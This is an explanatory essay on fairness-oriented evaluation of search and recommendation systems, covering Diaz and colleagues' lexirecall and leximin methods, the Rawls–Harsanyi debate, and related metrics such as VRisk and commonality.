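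This is probably because short lists leave many relevant items at the bottom for both systems, so fewer positions are left to compare. Other recall-based metrics are also sensitive to depth. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper found that experiments with them depended more on evaluation depth than experiments with utility-based metrics. Diaz and colleagues recommend deep lists for any evaluation of recall.

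It is less clear how often lexirecall would lead a developer to choose a different system. In a simulation that compared pairs of random rankings, AP and NDCG picked the better ranking for the worst-off user only about 55% of the time. But on deep lists from real systems, lexirecall agreed with NDCG as often as it did with recall in the top 1,000. Diaz and colleagues suggest that systems that do well at the top may tend to do well at the bottom too. They warn against relying on this, because a system could do well for large groups of users while consistently putting what a small group wants near the end.

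### Shuffling the relevant items

Even a perfect ranking has to put one relevant item after the others. If three relevant items fill the first three places, a user who wants only the third gets an AP of 1/3 (0.33), and gets that same score every time if the order is fixed.

Now suppose the system shuffles the three items for each request. Each item is equally likely to be first, second or third, so a user who wants only one of them gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61 on average. Users who want two or three items score higher, so 0.61 is the new minimum. Diaz and colleagues prove that shuffling in this way always serves the worst-off user at least as well as a fixed order, and they take this as a reason to explore systems that randomise their rankings.

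The improvement is an average over many requests, and in any single ranking someone's item still comes third. An average improvement may be acceptable for a musician whose songs appear in thousands of recommendations, but it does little for a person who searches once.

### Does the worst-off user exist?

An evaluator might object that the worst-off user is hypothetical. A request with 20 relevant items has about a million possible wish lists, and most of them probably belong to nobody. A system could therefore lose a comparison because it serves one of these hypothetical users poorly.

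Most of those lists don't matter, though, because the result for TSE requires only one person who wants the last relevant item and nothing else. Such people are easy to imagine in some kinds of search. A lawyer may be looking for the one document that proves a case, and a single earlier invention may invalidate a patent. The objection is even weaker for providers, because whichever item comes last belongs to one of them.

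The objection is harder to answer for everyday web search. Diaz and colleagues reply that labelling an item as relevant already implies a nonzero chance that someone wants it, and that their method is meant to emphasise people whom other metrics under-represent. They argue that clicks and user studies can't validate the method for the same reason, so they justify it from philosophy and economics. This makes the method hard to prove wrong, though a study could at least check whether people ever want only the items that systems tend to put last.

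The reply also depends heavily on each label. When assessors use grades, Diaz and colleagues count every item above the lowest grade as relevant, because a high grade may only reflect what the majority wants. A document that an assessor thought barely useful can therefore determine which system is judged better.

### When labels are missing

A missing label can be just as decisive. B beats A under lexirecall because B's last relevant item is at position 6 and A's is at position 10. But if the assessors overlooked a fourth relevant item, which A puts at 12 and B at 400, adding that label would make A the winner.

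Diaz and colleagues tested this by removing labels at random. The number of ties under lexirecall grew about as slowly as under AP and NDCG, and much more slowly than under the older recall measures. On the search data, lexirecall's preferences matched its full-label results about as well as those of AP and NDCG matched theirs. On the recommendation data, the older recall measures matched their own full-label results at least as well as lexirecall did, though Diaz and colleagues think this may be because those measures produced so many ties even with all the labels.

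Real gaps in the labels are rarely random. TREC's assessors usually judge only the pooled top results, so relevant items that every system ranked low are the most likely to lack labels. Lexirecall starts its comparison with those items, so the test with random gaps may make lexirecall look more reliable than it is.

Recommendation data have even larger gaps, since people rate only a few of the things they might like. The Amazon datasets average two or three relevant items per user, so the "worst-off user" is someone who wants the lowest-ranked of the two or three products that a customer happened to rate highly. If there is only one such product, comparing two rankings by RR, lexiprecision or lexirecall gives the same winner.

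Diaz and colleagues accept that their method "depends critically on having comprehensive relevance labels". A person may have few items labelled relevant because their tastes are narrow or because labels are missing, and the data don't show which. In the first case, Diaz and colleagues argue, lexirecall is still more sensitive than the older recall measures. In the second, they want researchers to find new ways of collecting more labels without disturbing users.

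## Why an average is a value judgement, and Diaz's worst-case alternative

Lexiprecision and lexirecall compare two rankings for a single request. A developer has to decide which of two systems is better across hundreds or thousands of requests, usually by averaging the scores. Diaz (2024) argues in *Pessimistic Evaluation* that averaging is a moral choice, because it determines how far good results for some people can make up for bad results for others.

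### What an average assumes

Diaz equates averaging with average utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement is the one in which people are best off on average. On this view, a gain of 0.1 for one person offsets a loss of 0.1 for another, however well or badly served each already is. Averaging can also give common needs more weight than rare ones. If a developer samples test requests from a search engine's traffic, popular subjects turn up more often and count for more. This effect is weaker in TREC's collections, where each request counts once regardless of how many people would make it.

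Diaz thinks the average may suit a company that wants to maximise engagement. It fits less well with the library tradition, since librarians' codes of ethics often call for equal access to information. He cites Johannes Britz, who drew on John Rawls's theory of justice to argue for judging access to information by how the worst-served people fare.

Diaz compares methods of combining scores partly by whether they have the Pareto property. A method has this property if it counts as an improvement any change that raises the score on one request without lowering any other. The average has it, but the median doesn't, because raising the worst score to the median doesn't change the median.

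Diaz applies Rawls's difference principle by preferring the system whose lowest score is higher. Rawls argued that people who didn't know which share of the benefits they would get would choose the arrangement in which the smallest share is largest.

The average and the difference principle can disagree even with three requests.

| System | Scores | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
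| Second | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The first system has the higher average, even though it fails completely on two requests out of three. The second is better under the difference principle, so no ranking of the two can satisfy both criteria.

### From the minimum to leximin

Comparing only the lowest scores rarely works, because most systems fail completely on at least one request. On TREC's 2021 Deep Learning passages task, 83% of the runs tied on their lowest NDCG score for the top ten results. The minimum also lacks the Pareto property. Scores of (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.8, 0.1) tie, although the first set is better for one user and worse for nobody.

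Diaz fixes both problems by applying leximin across requests, just as lexirecall applies it across the possible users of one request. In this example, the lowest scores tie at 0.1, so leximin compares the second-lowest scores, and 0.9 beats 0.8.

Researchers already had other ways to emphasise bad results. Ellen Voorhees used the geometric mean in TREC's 2004 Robust track, which focused on difficult requests. The geometric mean is the n-th root of the product of n scores, so a single very low score pulls it down sharply. It has the Pareto property but can violate the difference principle. Scores of (1, 0.9, 0.1) have a higher geometric mean than (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), 0.45 against 0.25, even though their lowest score is worse. Diaz treats this as a failure, but someone who doesn't already accept the difference principle may well prefer the first set of scores, since two users gain at least 0.65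 each and one loses 0.15.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, has a more serious fault. It is zero when all scores are equal, so it ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) above (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), although nobody is better off under the first. It even ranks (0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) above (0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3), where every score is higher. Of the methods Diaz examined, only leximin satisfies both the Pareto property and the difference principle for every metric.

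### How much the order of systems changes

Diaz tested leximin on 24 TREC datasets and three recommendation datasets, mostly using AP to score each request. He expected it to rank systems much as other worst-case methods do, and to agree less with the average. Its Kendall's tau was generally between 0.5 and 0.9 with the other worst-case methods, and between 0.2 and 0.6 with the average. The table shows some of the results, including those for a method that uses only the lowest-scoring quarter of requests.

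| Dataset | Tau with average | Tau with geometric mean | Tau with lowest quarter | Systems tied on the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 2004 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 54 of 110 |
| Web 2010 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 12 of 32 |
| Deep Learning documents 2021 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 21 of 66 |
| Deep Learning passages 2019 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 31 of 37 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 21 of 21 |
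| Beer Advocate | 0.77 | 0.86 | all tied | 21 of 21 |
| LibraryThing (books) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 21 of 21 |

In the three TREC tasks for which Diaz plotted the changes in rank, one system fell from 6th place under the average to 36th under leximin, and another rose from 31st to 9th.

Contrary to the expected pattern, on the 2019 passages leximin agreed more closely with the average than with three of the four other worst-case methods. Its agreement with the minimum is also partly automatic, because leximin departs from the minimum only to break ties.

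In recommendation, leximin agreed with the average much more. All 21 systems on each of the three datasets had a lowest score of zero, which is unsurprising with at least 6,000 users per dataset. Leximin therefore mostly ranked these systems by how many users had a score of zero, with fewer being better, and compared other users' scores only when those counts were equal.

Metrics that stop at the tenth result show much the same pattern. On Robust, leximin based on NDCG for the top ten ranked systems almost identically (tau of 0.99) to "success at ten", the share of requests with at least one relevant item in the top ten. That share is an average of ones and zeros. Diaz points out that leximin and the average always agree when a score can take only two values, so a developer who wants to reduce complete failures may not need leximin.

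Diaz recommends reporting leximin alongside the average rather than in place of it, especially in organisations that value equal access. He accepts that other aims call for different methods. For instance, a business that depends on subscribers might give their requests extra weight.

### Value judgements within one request

A single score can also be an average. Robertson interprets AP as an average over imagined users, so Diaz and colleagues argue that it too is utilitarian.

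Graded labels add a bias towards the majority, which is why lexirecall treats all grades above the lowest alike. Suppose most people who search for "jaguar" want the car, and assessors give high grades to pages that would satisfy many users. Ten pages about the car get the top grade and three about the animal get a lower one. Graded NDCG then gives a ranking a perfect score only if all ten car pages come first, so someone interested in the animal finds nothing until position 11.

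Fairness research offers a different remedy, but most of its measures for rankings aim to give providers equal exposure. Diaz and colleagues trace this to strict egalitarianism, which values equality itself, whereas Rawls's difference principle allows inequality that benefits the worst-off. For example, suppose two providers have one relevant item each and an item's exposure is 1 divided by its position. At positions 9 and 10 they get 0.11 and 0.10, and at positions 1 and 5 they get 1 and 0.20. A strict egalitarian prefers the first ranking, but the second is better under the difference principle because the worse-off provider gets twice as much exposure. Equal exposure is also impossible in one fixed ranking, so researchers who want it have to randomise the order or add up exposure over many rankings.

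### Would a rational person choose the average?

In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) rejected the argument that people who didn't know their place in society would choose to protect the worst-off. He argued that a rational person in that position would maximise expected utility, and that always choosing the option with the best worst case leads to absurd decisions. With an equal chance of being any of the three users in Diaz's example, that person would expect 0.33 from the first system and 0.30 from the second, and so would choose the first.

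Leximin can give results that are hard to accept. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on 999 requests and 0.01 on the last, while another scores 0.02 on all 1,000. Leximin prefers the second, even though 999 users get much worse results and the other user's improvement is too small to notice. Harsanyi also objected that Rawls's theory discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate in some way.

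In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not the technicalities of rational choice. Harsanyi gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone to represent impersonality. Rawls left probabilities out to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. A search company can estimate from its logs how often people make each request. Those logs would undermine Rawls's case if it depended on real ignorance of the odds, but if Moehler is right, they don't settle the dispute. Diaz presents the difference principle as what a chooser would "rationally decide", which is the version most open to Harsanyi's objection. The librarians' commitment to equal access is a stronger basis for Diaz's method because it doesn't depend on what a self-interested chooser would do.

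Harsanyi's argument doesn't fully justify the usual average either, because equal gains in a metric score may not be equally useful, a point raised in the dispute over interval scales. If gains matter more to badly served users, a utilitarian should average the benefits instead of the scores. One way to do this is to use the geometric mean, which ranks systems by the average logarithm of their scores. Like leximin, it ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) above (1, 0.9, 0.1), but it doesn't let a tiny improvement for one user outweigh everything else.

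### When one odd request decides

Leximin is also vulnerable to mistakes in the data. Suppose assessors label an irrelevant page as the only relevant item for one of 50 requests. One system ranks it 900th and the other 950th. If both systems score lowest on this request, the first system wins, whatever happened on the other 49. Adding requests doesn't reliably help, because any new request that produces a new lowest score can overturn the result.

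Diaz acknowledges that leximin isn't a statistical method, and he suggests a smoothed version as a first step towards one. It adds up each system's k lowest scores and compares the totals. If they tie, it moves the group of k up one place in the sorted list and compares the new totals. With k = 1 this is ordinary leximin, and with k equal to the number of requests it ranks systems in the same order as the average.

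For example, leximin ranks (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) above (0.25, 0.25, 0) because its lowest score is higher. With k = 2, the two lowest scores total 0.2 and 0.25 respectively, so (0.25, 0.25, 0) ranks higher. On the Robust data, the ranking of systems shifted gradually from leximin's to the average's as k increased.

Smoothing reduces the influence of an odd request but doesn't remove it, because a mislabelled request can still be among the k lowest-scoring requests and change the result of a close comparison. The evaluator also has to choose k, which determines how much the worst-served users count.

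Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025), in *Diversification as Risk Minimization*, make a similar compromise for requests with several meanings. Their metric, VRisk, looks at the worst-served users, 10% by default, and averages how far the ranking falls short of the best one for each user's meaning. They reject the strict worst case because a meaning that one searcher in a million has in mind could then determine the ranking. They also prove that some common diversity metrics reduce to ordinary average relevance when a ranking's score is the sum of its items' scores, so those metrics don't protect minority meanings. Their algorithm, VRisker, builds a ranking by repeatedly adding the item that lowers VRisk most. Compared with sorting by average relevance, it typically cut VRisk by 20% to 30%. In the best case, it cut VRisk by 33% while lowering average relevance by 2%. Unlike leximin, VRisker needs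 an estimate of how many users have each meaning in mind.

### What could show a worst-case method to be wrong?

Diaz defends leximin across requests as he does lexirecall, with philosophical principles and comparisons with other methods instead of user studies. Such methods can still be criticized, because a counterexample can show that a method lacks a property its designer wants, as Diaz's examples do for the Gini coefficient.

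Data could also show that leximin is too unreliable to use. It produces very few ties, and its agreement with the geometric mean shows that its order isn't random, but neither result shows that the order would hold for different requests. A more direct check would be to split the requests randomly in half, order the systems on each half, and compare the two orders. If they agreed much less under leximin than under the average, a developer would have good reason to distrust large moves such as the fall from 6th to 36th.

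Diaz and colleagues also say that consistently poor service can drive users away, which would give even a utilitarian company a practical reason to care about the worst-off users. A company could test this by checking whether a system with better worst-case scores keeps more of its badly served users. A negative result would weaken the business case but not the ethical one. Clicks can show which users are dissatisfied, but neither clicks nor an average can show whose dissatisfaction should count most.

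### Other values and other scales

*Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) bases a metric on a different ideal, taken from public broadcasting, that a whole population should share an experience of diverse culture. Editors choose neglected categories, such as films by women. The metric estimates the share of a category that each user will come across, then multiplies these shares across all users. With two users, shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, although the averages are equal. Commonality's rank correlation (tau) with NDCG, which measures personalised accuracy, was −0.21 for films, 0.45 for music and 0.07 for books, so accuracy is a poor guide to commonality. Its tau with an existing measure of variety within recommendations was much higher, at 0.73 to 0.85. Ferraro and colleagues chose the test categories themselves, so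 the results don't show how the metric would work with real editors. They also say they have no external measure to validate it against.

In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2023) question whether one metric can suit everyone. Scaling laws describe how an AI model's measured performance improves with more training data, computing power or model size. Diaz and Madaio argue that larger evaluation datasets include more communities, which may disagree about what a good output is, so a single score becomes more likely to misrepresent some of them. They support this with earlier research instead of a new experiment. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that a rising score means improvement for everyone, but it doesn't show that models stop improving, although the title might suggest that.

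Their argument also creates a problem for leximin, which has to put everyone's scores on one scale to identify who is worst off. Diaz and Madaio suggest judging a system by how well it serves the worst-off group according to that group's own values. But if one group cares about accuracy and another about respectful language, an evaluator still has to decide how to compare scores on the two. They also warn that some groups' values may be toxic, and that existing methods for resolving conflicts between values, such as town halls and design workshops, mostly suit small groups.
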